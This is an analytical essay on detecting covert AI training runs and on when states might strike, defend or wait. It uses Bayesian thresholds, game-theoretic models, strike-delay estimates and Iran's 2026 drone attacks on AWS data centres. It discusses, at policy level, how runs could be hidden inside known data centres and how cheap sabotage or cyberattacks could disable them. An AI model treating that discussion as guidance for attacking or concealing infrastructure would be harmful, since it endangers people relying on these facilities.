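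Two features of a technology affect how closely inspectors must look and how much else they will see. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look alike, whether countries develop and deploy them in the same way, and how quickly one can become the other. The harder it is to tell them apart, the closer inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If it is used everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one weapon will see much else, and the host has more to lose.

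| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| **Many uses** | Agreement possible with limited or no inspections: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, modern drones, satellites since 1970 |

Long-range rockets moved from one of these groups to another. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for spaceflight. The United States would not agree to a missile freeze without inspections, which the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos while space rockets stood on well-known launch pads. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, so the superpowers reached an agreement without inspections. Space technology moved in the opposite direction. A craft that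 can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and by the 1980s satellites served so many purposes that the United States considered inspections an unacceptable risk.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. An American official wrote in 1967 that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". States accepted inspectors anyway, because a tour of an enrichment plant discloses little about tanks, aircraft or the rest of industry. West Germany worried that inspectors sent by the Soviets would steal nuclear know-how, but it raised no wider security objection. It also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

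Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some changed over time. They rate the support as strong in 23 episodes. However, they did the coding themselves, and the dead zone contains only five episodes. One is motor vehicles, which states had little reason to ban. Another is biotechnology since 1953, where states did reach an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no means of verification, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme.

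Vaynman and Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in the dead zone. They call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed because inspectors would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the model. Instead, they propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree to give military AI systems recognisable features, such as special hardware or safety protocols.

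The argument is strongest against a treaty that permits civilian AI and bans military AI. To enforce a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would instead have to tell training from inference and large runs from small ones, and could ignore the model's purpose. The experiments with power meters and chip readings suggest that inspectors may be able to do this without seeing the weights or the data, at least on a small scale. Integration remains a serious obstacle, since a large cloud data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army at the same time. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible because companies will want to publicise them, which would not hold for a project that a government had ordered its companies to hide.

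### A simulated race between hiding and finding

Past cases may be a poor guide if the technology of concealment or detection changes. Allison and Herzog simulate such a change for nuclear weapons. They give technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, including AI and 3D printing, a score of 20 in 2025, and detection technologies a score of 50. The gap is the first score minus the second, so it starts at −30. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

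0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)).

In this model, detection is nearly certain at the start, but its probability falls to 55% when the scores are equal and 12% once hiding is ten points ahead, and never drops below 10%. States attempt a secret programme at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. Multiplying that rate by the chance of a miss and summing over ten years gives R, the expected number of undetected attempts. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R).

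The hiding score grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, and the scenarios differ in how fast it first doubles. Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. Ordinary progress adds 5 points to detection in year three and 4 in year seven. A crash programme adds 12 points in year one and 10 each in years three and six, and it also makes detection more sensitive to the gap between hiding and detection. Some scenarios include opportunism, in which states attempt secret programmes up to four times as often once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

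| Doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Crash programme | Ordinary, with opportunism | Crash programme, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection helps a great deal when concealment improves slowly. When concealment improves very fast, better detection hardly helps, and Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technologies themselves or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

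Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the analysis rather than as a forecast, which is wise, because several results follow closely from the inputs. In the slowest scenario, the crash programme leaves detection with a score of 82. By the model's own equation, the score for hiding passes 82 about four months after the ten-year simulation ends, so a slightly longer simulation would look much less reassuring. The starting assumption is also generous to detection. Allison and Herzog chose the slope of the curve to match the IAEA's goal of about 90% detection for significant diversions of nuclear material, but with a gap of −30 the formula puts the chance of missing a programme today at less than one in 100,000, a lower miss rate than intelligence agencies have ever achieved.

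The rate of attempts has the same bias as the known cases. The choice of 0.05 is based partly on the two programmes begun since 1991 that outsiders have uncovered, or about 0.06 a year, but that is a rate of discoveries. If agencies found only half the programmes, states would be attempting them twice as often, and without opportunism every value of R would double. The model also gives each attempt a single chance of detection, whereas the real programmes ran for years before anyone exposed them. Because the model has no false alarms, it cannot show whether a more sensitive detector would have prevented the mistake of 2003 or made it more likely.

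### Enrichment plants and data centres

In both enrichment plants and data centres, the same machines can do permitted or forbidden work, and the building does not show which. Both depend on equipment that few companies can make, so investigators can follow purchases. The last step towards a weapon or an attack is the hardest to see. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble a nuclear weapon in a small laboratory, which is why monitoring concentrates on the production of uranium and plutonium. Adapting a finished AI model for an attack likewise takes far less computing power than training it.

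A frontier training run is much easier to notice than a centrifuge plant because it uses far more electricity. A modern centrifuge plant that could supply one bomb a year needs a few hundred kilowatts at most, about as much as a supermarket. The Grok 4 training run needed about 200 megawatts, hundreds of times more. The fact that Natanz and Fordow stayed hidden for years therefore does not show that a state could hide a data centre of that size. But a state might hide a run inside a known data centre, as Iraq hid weapons work in buildings at its known nuclear site at Tuwaitha.

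Most of the other differences favour whoever is hiding the run. Work with uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect afterwards, as they did at the Syrian reactor site the year after the raid, although it had been bulldozed. A chip keeps no such trace of a training run unless someone has set it up to keep a record. Inspectors can also weigh the uranium entering and leaving a plant, whereas unused computing time disappears. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount from which a bomb might be possible, but there is no equivalent number of FLOP at which a model becomes dangerous.

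Large data centres are also much more common in civilian use than uranium enrichment plants. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, mostly at a handful of large plants, whereas there are hundreds of large data centres, most of which do ordinary work. An intelligence agency therefore has more civilian sites that it could mistake for covert ones, and an attacker has more places to hit. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, argues in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that crippling America's AI industry by physical attack would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. A covert project might be concentrated at fewer sites, but an attacker could not be sure of having found them all.

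Timing is the other large difference. Israel bombed the al-Kibar reactor before it had started operating, so it had produced no plutonium. A training run can finish within months, and its product is a file that the owner can copy. A state that discovers the site a week after the file has been copied elsewhere could destroy every chip there without affecting the model.

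## When an alarm would justify a strike, defence or waiting

A government that receives an alarm about a covert training run can attack the site, strengthen its defences or wait. The best choice depends on how likely it is that the run exists and on the losses each response would cause and prevent. In the simplest version of the problem, one state decides once, and its rival's willingness to start a covert run does not depend on how well that state can detect one.

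### How likely a run is after an alarm

The prior is the probability that a covert run exists before anyone raises an alarm. Bayes' rule combines it with the hit rate and the false alarm rate to give p, the probability after the alarm:

p = (prior × hit rate) / (prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false alarm rate).

After an alarm, the probability that a run exists is the chance that a run exists and sets off an alarm, divided by the chance of any alarm, true or false.

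Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the prior is 5%, the hit rate 80% and the false alarm rate 10%. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 involve a covert run. The agency raises the alarm in 40 of those, and in 95 of the 950 cases without a run. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, so p is about 30%. If the false alarm rate were 1%, there would be about ten false alarms, and p would be about 81%.

A better hit rate would help much less. An agency that never missed a run but kept the 10% false alarm rate would raise p only to 34%.

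The prior also matters a great deal. With the 10% false alarm rate, an alarm would raise a government's estimate to 67% if its prior was 20%, but to less than 8% if its prior was 1%. Two allies could therefore see the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about whether to attack.

### Three thresholds

Suppose that a covert run would cost the state D if it did nothing. A strike costs C whether or not there is a run, and has a probability s of averting the whole loss. Defence costs K and averts a share d of the loss. The expected losses are then:

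- waiting: pD
- defending: K + p(1 − d)D
- striking: C + p(1 − s)D

Comparing them in pairs gives the thresholds:

- A strike beats waiting when p exceeds C/(sD).
- Defence beats waiting when p exceeds K/(dD).
- A strike beats defence when p(s − d)D exceeds C − K.

For the invented example, let C = 20, s = 0.5, D = 100, K = 4 and d = 0.25. A strike then beats waiting if p is above 40%, defence beats waiting above 16%, and a strike beats defence above 64%. The state should wait if p is below 16%, defend if it is between 16% and 64%, and strike if it is higher. A workable defence raises the strike threshold from 40% to 64%, because defence beats both striking and waiting between those values.

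| Situation | p | Loss from waiting | Loss from defending | Loss from striking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm (10% false alarm rate) | 1.2% | 1.2 | 4.9 | 20.6 | Wait |
| Alarm, 10% false alarm rate | 30% | 29.6 | 26.2 | 34.8 | Defend |
| Alarm, 1% false alarm rate | 81% | 80.8 | 64.6 | 60.4 | Strike |

The advantage of striking in the last row is small. If C were 25 instead of 20, defence would be better even after the more reliable alarm. A strike is worthwhile only if the false alarm rate stays below about 2.4%.

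A state could also both strike and defend. If defence averts a quarter of the loss that remains after a strike, adding a strike to an existing defence is worthwhile when p is above 53%. This threshold is lower than 64%, but still well above the 30% that the noisier alarm gives.

### Cheap strikes and the cost of errors

If the loss from a strike falls from 20 to 10, the state prefers striking to defence once the probability of a covert run exceeds 24%, rather than 64%. After the noisier alarm that probability is about 30%, so the state strikes. Out of every 1,000 cases, it attacks 95 rivals that had no covert run and 40 that did.

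The state gains very little by accepting those 95 mistakes. Its average loss over all 1,000 cases, including those with no alarm, is 4.35 per case if it strikes after every alarm and 4.54 if it defends instead. The calculation leaves out the damage to a wrongly attacked country, except to the extent that retaliation increases the state's own loss.

The risk of a mistaken strike grows if the state faces the same decision repeatedly. If the false alarm rate is 10% a year and errors in different years are independent, a rival that never starts a covert run still has a 65% chance of setting off at least one alarm in ten years. A state that strikes on every alarm would therefore probably attack that rival within the decade. With a rate of 1% a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is just under 10%.

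A single missed detection does more harm than a single false alarm. When the agency stays silent, p falls to about 1%, so the state sensibly waits, and if there was a run, it loses 100. In the example where C is 20, a state that struck a real covert run would still lose 70 on average, because half of strikes fail. The missed detection therefore adds a loss of 30, compared with 20 for a strike on an innocent rival and 4 for an unnecessary defence.

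Unnecessary defence may cost even less in practice, because software flaws that a state repairs after a false alarm are still closed to other attackers. But this only works if the state can build a useful defence. If it could do little against the feared model, so that d was 0.05, defence would be worth its cost only when p exceeded 80%.

### Waiting for a second signal

Suppose the state can get a second report after the noisier alarm, from a source with the same error rates. If the second source also raises the alarm, p rises from 30% to 77%, which is enough to justify a strike. If it finds nothing, p falls to about 9%, and the state should wait. The second report is valuable because either result would change the decision.

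Defending immediately, without a second report, gives an expected loss of 26.2. Doing nothing until the second report arrives, and then using it to decide whether to strike or wait, reduces the loss to 23.9. The best plan is to start defending at once and strike only if the second report confirms the alarm, which reduces the loss to 23.5.

These figures assume that the two sources' errors are independent. If both rely on the same satellite image, for example, their agreement leaves p at 30%.

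They also assume a strike will be as effective later as it is now. A state that has already built its defences should strike after the second alarm only if s is still above about 35%. Once somebody has copied the finished weights to another site, s may be close to zero. The United States needed months to arrange its visit to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, long enough for a 100-day training run to finish. If a second signal would take that long, the state may have to choose between striking on weak evidence and relying on defence alone.

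### How long a strike would delay a rival

In the example, a strike either averts the whole loss or does nothing. A real strike would more likely delay the rival, so s is better understood as the share of the loss that the delay would prevent. One researcher has quantitatively modelled how long such a delay might last, but for attacks on the whole AI industry of the United States or China, which is a larger task than destroying one covert site.

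It measures progress in effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result therefore doubles effective compute. The model works in four steps:

- Choose the amount of effective compute that a feared model would need. The researcher uses milestones from the AI Futures Project, including superintelligence.
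- Forecast each country's supply of chips and how they are distributed among data centres. The model gives China 9% of the world's computing power by the time of the strike.
- Estimate how quickly algorithms will improve with that supply, since researchers need chips for their experiments.
- Remove the chips that the strike destroys, recalculate, and see how much later the country reaches the chosen amount.

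| Attack | Effect on the rival's progress |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | Longest delay nearly ten times as great, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | Longest delay not much greater, but a late attack loses less of its effect |
| Both, followed by destroying 90% of new computing power every month | Much greater delay |

None of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years if launched in the last year before the rival would have built it. The researcher suggests thinking of a strike as delaying superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

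Destroying 90% of a country's chips has little effect because the supply is growing fast. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and expects to have 300 a year later. An attack destroys 90 of them, but the factories still deliver the 200 new units it was expecting. After a year the country has 210 units, which puts it only about four months behind schedule.

In the model, the victim's government can also respond by giving 90% of the surviving computing power, and of all later deliveries, to the leading AI company, which uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the effect of attacking chips and factories together. If only the factories are attacked, the leading company could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. A blockade of Taiwan meant to slow the American project might therefore speed it up.

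Two assumptions make these delays short. The first is that the victim keeps building at the planned rate, although investors and insurers might refuse to pay for sites that a foreign power is bombing. The second is that AI systems increasingly improve their own algorithms, so progress continues on few chips. If algorithms improved more slowly, lost chips would matter more. Another assumption favours the attacker, which is presumed able to destroy the chosen share of chips. The researcher expects this to require hitting several dozen sites, many with more than one building or power connection, and considers a Chinese attack on that scale against the United States almost infeasible.

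The model estimates the effect of destroying a chosen percentage of computing power, regardless of how many sites that takes. It has no separate estimate for hidden data centres, which lower the percentage an attacker can destroy. This reduction matters most for very large attacks, because each further loss of chips slows research more as the number remaining approaches zero.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing power slows research by a factor of six. This implies, roughly, that an attacker who destroyed 99% of a rival's chips would slow its research by a factor of 36, before any rebuilding. If the rival had hidden 5% of its chips and the attacker destroyed 99% of the rest, the factor would be about 9. Dispersing chips among many known sites would also protect them, because an attacker would have to hit more targets.

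A strike on a single covert site might be more effective if the rival had put its best researchers and most of its spare chips there. But a rival with other large data centres could resume the run elsewhere from a saved copy of the weights, losing only the work done since that copy.

In the invented example, a strike can be better than defence only if s exceeds d + (C − K)/D, which is 0.41, even if the state is certain that the run exists. If a two-year delay would prevent only a third of the loss, no improvement in detection could justify the strike. A delay is worth more to a state that has a plan for the extra time, such as finishing its own defences or negotiating a treaty, though a rival that has just been bombed may be unwilling to negotiate.

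Strikes on chip factories delay a rival longest while it still lacks most of the chips it will need, but at that stage nobody has seen a dangerous model. By the time the evidence is strong enough to raise p, a strike may delay the rival much less.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres

Iran's strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were the best-documented attacks on data centres in 2026. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities the next day, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. AWS said that drones directly hit two of them, in the United Arab Emirates, and that one landed near the third, in Bahrain.

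The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Goel (2026), in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, reported that two of the three availability zones in the Emirates were badly impaired. An availability zone is a group of data centres kept separate from the others in its region, so customers can keep working if one fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline.

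AWS first spoke of a prolonged recovery, but by September some of the losses were clearly permanent. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported AWS's statement that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had spread over more zones than the system could tolerate losing. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, many using backups. In late October, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) still described services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates as unavailable. AWS was replacing equipment in the Emirates and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

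A small number of drones can therefore disable a large data centre for nearly eight months, more than twice the length of a 100-day training run. AI sites may be easier to hit. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* points out that they tend to be much bigger than the cloud facilities Iran damaged, and gives an estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, including chips.

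AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the early disruption from the strikes as localised and limited, because customers could move their work to AWS's many other regions. This fits the strike model, in which an attacker can shut a site for much longer than it delays the owner's whole programme. A covert project with only one site would have fewer alternatives than Amazon did.

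The attacks are weak evidence about the other parts of the decision. Iran did not have to find a hidden site, and none of the reports describes a frontier training run at the facilities. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said the Bahrain facility was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. Iran was already at war, so attacking a data centre added less to its risks than it would for a country at peace. The sites were also within about 200 miles of Iran, whereas much of China and the United States is far from any hostile launch site.

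Amazon's recovery has been slow, but a government might rebuild faster. A company has good commercial reasons not to install expensive equipment where another drone may hit it, whereas a government that believed its survival depended on finishing a model might accept that risk or move the surviving chips.

The attacks have affected how companies and governments in the Gulf plan new sites. EnterpriseAM reports that construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects has generally continued, but the Emirates are considering whether to spread a planned 5-gigawatt campus across the country. Emirati officials have also discussed building underground and putting drone defences beside data centres, according to Hindustan Times. The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) quotes an executive at the software company Oracle who said it was "reluctant to explain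 where they all are" because of the security situation. If more companies keep their locations secret for ordinary security reasons like Oracle's, an undisclosed data centre becomes weaker evidence of a covert project. Dispersed and buried sites are also harder to destroy.

### Retaliation and sabotage

Most of the harm to a state that struck a major power would come from that power's response. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's AI data centres, so estimates of this harm (C) rest on judgement and rather distant precedents, such as Israel's peacetime raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons.

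Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to rule out a strike. Continuing with invented numbers, suppose retaliation would cause a loss of 5,000, fifty times the loss from the covert run, and a strike has a 1% chance of provoking it. This adds 50 to the expected loss from striking, raising C from 20 to 70. The threshold C/(sD) is then 140%, so the state should not strike even if it is certain the run exists.

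The cost may also depend on whether the alarm was correct. A government caught with a covert run might prefer to keep quiet about it, as Syria did after Israel bombed its reactor, while an innocent one would have every reason to publicise the attack and retaliate. If C₁ is the cost of striking a real covert run and C₀ the cost of striking an innocent rival, a strike beats waiting when

p > C₀ / (sD − C₁ + C₀),

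provided that sD is greater than C₁. When both costs are 20, this gives the original 40%. If striking an innocent rival costs 40 instead, the threshold rises to 57%.

American analysts have begun to discuss the options openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), whose lead author is the former White House official Jacob Stokes, considers how the United States and China might behave as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches. CNAS's summary recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* goes further, presenting the report as a proposal to attack China. Yet the article quotes Stokes as calling missiles and bombs the most dangerous option and saying that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

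China's state-run press objected even to discussion of such strikes. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers* called the idea "indistinguishable from terrorism" and stressed that both countries are nuclear powers. A newspaper editorial is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would respond to an attack, since threats are easy to make and both sides have an interest in making retaliation seem likely.

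Sabotage without bombs would probably be cheaper. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report concluding that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading American AI data centres for months. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* covers work by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, who treat chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as resources that an adversary could exploit. Both studies examine vulnerability rather than actual sabotage that delayed a frontier model, so neither provides a measured value of s.

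Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cyberattack costs 5 and has a 30% chance of averting the loss. It would be better than defence whenever p exceeded 20%, and the original strike would be better than the cyberattack only above 75%. The noisier alarm would therefore justify a cyberattack, and defence alone would be best only between 16% and 20%. Low-cost sabotage reduces the pressure to bomb a suspected site, but it also makes attacks on innocent rivals more common, because weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

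These advantages may not last. A successful cyberattack often reveals the flaw it used, and the victim can then repair it, disconnect its most important systems from outside networks and screen its staff more carefully. These changes would lower s for the next attempt. If the victim identifies the attacker, it may also retaliate, including against the attacker's own data centres, and the attacker could lose much more than it put into the operation.

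### How much a state has to lose

The loss D is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, and the one informed people disagree about most. It has to account for the chance that the covert run produces nothing very dangerous. Suppose a model able to neutralise a rival's nuclear forces would cause a loss of 1,000. If only one covert run in ten would produce such a model and the others would do no harm, D is 100.

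Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the case for MAIM, the theory of deterrence by sabotage, which treats a rival's superintelligence as a threat to national survival. On that view, D is enormous. CNAS is more sceptical that the technology would bring power. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and that this might sometimes be unworkable. The two positions are about different systems, since AGI usually means roughly human-level ability, well short of superintelligence. A government that detected a covert run would have trouble knowing whether the run was likely to produce AGI, superintelligence or neither.

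A leader's estimate of D can matter more than the quality of the intelligence. If D is 10 in the example, waiting is best at any probability. If D is 1,500, the threshold for preferring a strike to defence falls to about 4%, which is below the 5% prior, so a leader with no detection system would attack on suspicion alone. Adding 50 to the cost of the strike for possible nuclear retaliation would raise the threshold only to about 18%, and the noisier alarm would still justify a strike.

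For such a leader, a reliable agency is most useful when it raises no alarm. If the agency detects 80% of covert runs, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of a run from 5% to about 1%, and defence again becomes better than a strike. The leader will be reassured only if they believe the agency would probably have found a run. Before 2003, American analysts did not treat the lack of evidence of weapons programmes in Iraq as a sign that there were none.

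Evidence about D may also come too late to help. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither a distinct event nor observable from outside. A state could then confirm that a covert run exists and know its chip count to within a few per cent, but still have to guess D, which determines whether attacking makes sense.

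## Models of a rival who can hide and a state that can strike

The calculations so far assumed a fixed 5% chance of a covert run before any alarm. But a rival's government decides whether to start a run, and it will consider how likely the other side is to find the run and attack it. Game theorists study such problems by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Some of the earlier results reverse once the rival can respond.

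### A small illustrative game

The game below uses invented numbers, because nobody knows any government's real payoffs. A rival chooses whether to start a covert run. The state's intelligence agency then raises an alarm or stays silent, with hit rate h and false alarm rate f, and the state decides whether to strike. The rival gains G if a covert run succeeds. It loses L if the state strikes, whether or not it had a run, and a strike stops a run with probability s. The state's losses are the same as before, so it prefers striking to waiting when the probability of a run exceeds the earlier threshold, p* = C/(sD) = 40%.

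With these payoffs, if the rival never started a run, every alarm would be false and the state would ignore them all, so the rival could safely start one. If the rival started runs often, the state would strike after every alarm, and the rival would do better to stop. In an equilibrium between these extremes, the rival starts a run with probability x and the state strikes after an alarm with probability r.

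The rival's rate x has to leave the state undecided after an alarm, so the probability of a run given an alarm must equal the threshold:

xh / (xh + (1 − x)f) = p*.

Solving for x gives

x = p*f / ((1 − p*)h + p*f).

The state's rate r has to leave the rival undecided too. A rival with a covert run suffers a strike with probability hr, so its expected payoff is G − hrsG − hrL. A rival without one suffers a strike only after a false alarm, and its expected payoff is −frL. Setting the two equal gives

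r = G / (hsG + (h − f)L).

With a hit rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 10% and a threshold of 40%, the probability that the rival trains covertly, x, is 0.04/0.52, or 7.7%. If G and L are both 50 and s is 0.5, the probability that the state strikes after an alarm, r, is 50/55, or 91%. The agency raises an alarm in about 15% of plays of the game, and the state strikes in 14%.

Because governments do not make these decisions at random, one can read x as the state's uncertainty about the kind of leader it faces, and r as the rival's uncertainty about how the state will react.

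The formula for x does not include G or L, so harsher punishment in this game does not change how often the rival starts covert runs. If each strike did more damage, the state would strike less often, because fewer strikes would keep the rival indifferent about starting a covert run.

### How the rival's response changes the results

The table shows what to expect in 1,000 plays. Each of the last three rows changes one thing about the base case.

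| | Covert runs | Strikes | Strikes on innocent rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 77 | 140 | 84 |
| False alarm rate of 1% instead of 10% | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Strikes cost the state half as much | 30 | 110 | 88 |
| Defence available after an alarm | 182 | 202 | 73 |

Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% reduces covert runs to about 0.8% of plays and strikes to 1.4%. The calculation with a fixed prior suggested that better detection would lead to more strikes, since only the more reliable alarm justified one. That calculation left out the rival's response to better detection, which is to start fewer covert runs when starting one makes a strike more likely.

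In this equilibrium, an alarm means a 40% chance of a run however good the detector is, because the rival starts just enough runs to keep the state undecided about striking. So 60% of strikes hit an innocent rival in both of the first two rows. The better detector leads to far fewer strikes, both correct and mistaken. Raising the hit rate alone helps much less. An agency that caught every run but kept the 10% false alarm rate would reduce covert runs only from 7.7% to 6.3% of plays.

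Reducing the downside of a strike for the state also deters covert runs. If C falls from 20 to 10, the threshold falls to 20% and the rival starts a run in only 3% of plays. But the state now strikes on weaker evidence. The share of strikes that hit an innocent rival rises from 60% to 80%, and the number of such strikes rises slightly.

The strangest result is in the last row, where the state has the defence described earlier and defending is assumed to also deprive the rival of a quarter of its gain. This option raises the strike threshold to 64%, so the rival risks more covert runs, and the state's average loss doubles from 7.7 to 15.5. With a fixed prior, the option could only have helped the state. The result depends on the game leaving out the cost of the run itself. A defence that made a covert run worth less than its cost would stop the runs without any strikes.

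Deterrence also depends on the rival knowing how good the detector is. Suppose the state secretly cuts its false alarm rate to 1% and the rival goes on starting runs in 7.7% of plays. An alarm now means an 87% chance of a run, so the state strikes after every alarm, which happens in about 7% of plays. If the rival had known about the improvement, the state would have struck in only 1.4% of plays. In this game, the state loses most of the deterrent value of its improvement by keeping it secret, though intelligence agencies usually have good reasons to hide what they can detect.

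### When the equilibrium fails

The formula for r makes sense only if the answer is at most 1. If G is 100 and L stays at 50, it gives 1.33, which means that a strike after every alarm would not be enough to deter the rival. The equilibrium exists only when

L/G ≥ (1 − hs) / (h − f),

which in the base case means that L must be at least 86% of G. Better detection may not solve this problem. Even a perfect detector would leave a rival with a gain of 100 only just undecided, because half of strikes fail. To deter a rival that badly wants the model, the state would need strikes that work more often or hurt more.

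The equilibrium also disappears if a strike would expose the state to too much harm. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation raised the threshold for striking to 140%, so the state would never strike. A rival that knows this can start a run whenever it likes, and an alarm is useful only as a prompt to build defences. This may well describe the United States and China.

A worse equilibrium also exists for all the numbers in the base case. If the rival expects an attack whatever it does, it might as well start a covert run, since it will suffer the damage anyway and half of strikes fail. The state, certain that there is a run, attacks without waiting for an alarm, and each side's expectation proves correct. In a third equilibrium, between the other two, the rival starts a run 75% of the time, and the state strikes after every alarm and about one-sixth of the time when there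 is no alarm. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium two governments would reach, so a state that talks as if an attack were inevitable could encourage the runs it fears.

The state would do best if it could commit in advance to striking after slightly more than 91% of alarms. The rival would then never start a run, and the state's average loss would fall from 7.7 to 1.8. But every alarm would then be false, and a government that knew this would have no reason to carry out the threat. A machine that launched strikes automatically would reliably carry it out, but it would attack an innocent rival in 9% of plays.

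### Preventive war when arming is secret

Political scientists and economists have built more careful versions of this game, mostly with Iraq in mind. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, so the threat of war can deter them. Many scholars had considered such a shift enough to cause a preventive war. In the paper's model, peace prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent, because the state knows that investing would bring on a war. When a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

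The small game has the same property, since x is zero when the false alarm rate is zero. Debs and Monteiro attribute the 2003 invasion of Iraq to a combination of two problems: Iraq could not commit to never building nuclear weapons, and the United States could not establish that Iraq wasn't trying to build them. They also consider inspections when the stronger state may want to attack for other reasons, such as control of its rival's resources, in which case proof of innocence does little to protect the rival.

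The distinction between growth and deliberate arming fits AI imperfectly, because companies advance the frontier for commercial reasons without any government deciding to arm. A threat to strike covert runs might deter a government from hiding one, but it would do little to stop a company from openly training a similar model. The peaceful result also requires a credible threat of war, which is hard to make against a nuclear power.

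### Intelligence of known accuracy

In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) let a country without a bomb prove its innocence by opening its facilities, an option missing from the small game. Some countries lose little by doing this, while others would rather be attacked, and the attacker does not know which kind it faces. Saddam Hussein may have been the second kind, since he feared that showing weakness would encourage Iran and Israel. The attacker's intelligence is right with the same probability whether or not there is a bomb, and both sides know that probability.

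Their worked example uses these payoffs, where higher is better:

| Outcome | Suspected country | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Builds, no attack | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't build, no attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| Doesn't build, attack | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Builds, attack | 0 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't build, opens its facilities | 0.135 if opening is cheap; under 0.05 if costly | 1 |

In the model, nine in ten countries are of the type that would be hurt by opening up. The attacker would rather attack by mistake than leave a real bomb in place, and its strike threshold works out to 53%.

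The main result is that the attacker's behaviour changes abruptly at a certain level of accuracy. Let u be the suspected country's payoff when it has no bomb and the attacker leaves it alone, and v its payoff when it has no bomb and the attacker strikes. The cut-off is

(1 − v) / (1 − v + u).

Above this accuracy threshold, the attacker is cautious, never attacking after a report of "no bomb" and only sometimes after a report of "bomb". Below the threshold, the attacker is aggressive. It attacks after every report of "bomb" and some reports of "no bomb", because it knows that poor intelligence tempts countries to build a bomb. If a country values being left alone enough that u + v is at least 1, the attacker is cautious at any accuracy.

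In the example the cut-off is 0.9/1.05, or 86%. The paper gives 0.818, apparently through an arithmetic slip, but this does not affect its conclusion. The attacker's intelligence is 80% accurate, which is on the aggressive side of the cut-off. A country with much to lose from opening builds a bomb 82% of the time, and the attacker strikes in 73% of plays. Even when such a country has built nothing and intelligence has correctly reported this, the attacker strikes 37.5% of the time. A strike of this kind happens in only about 5% of plays, because most of these countries do build.

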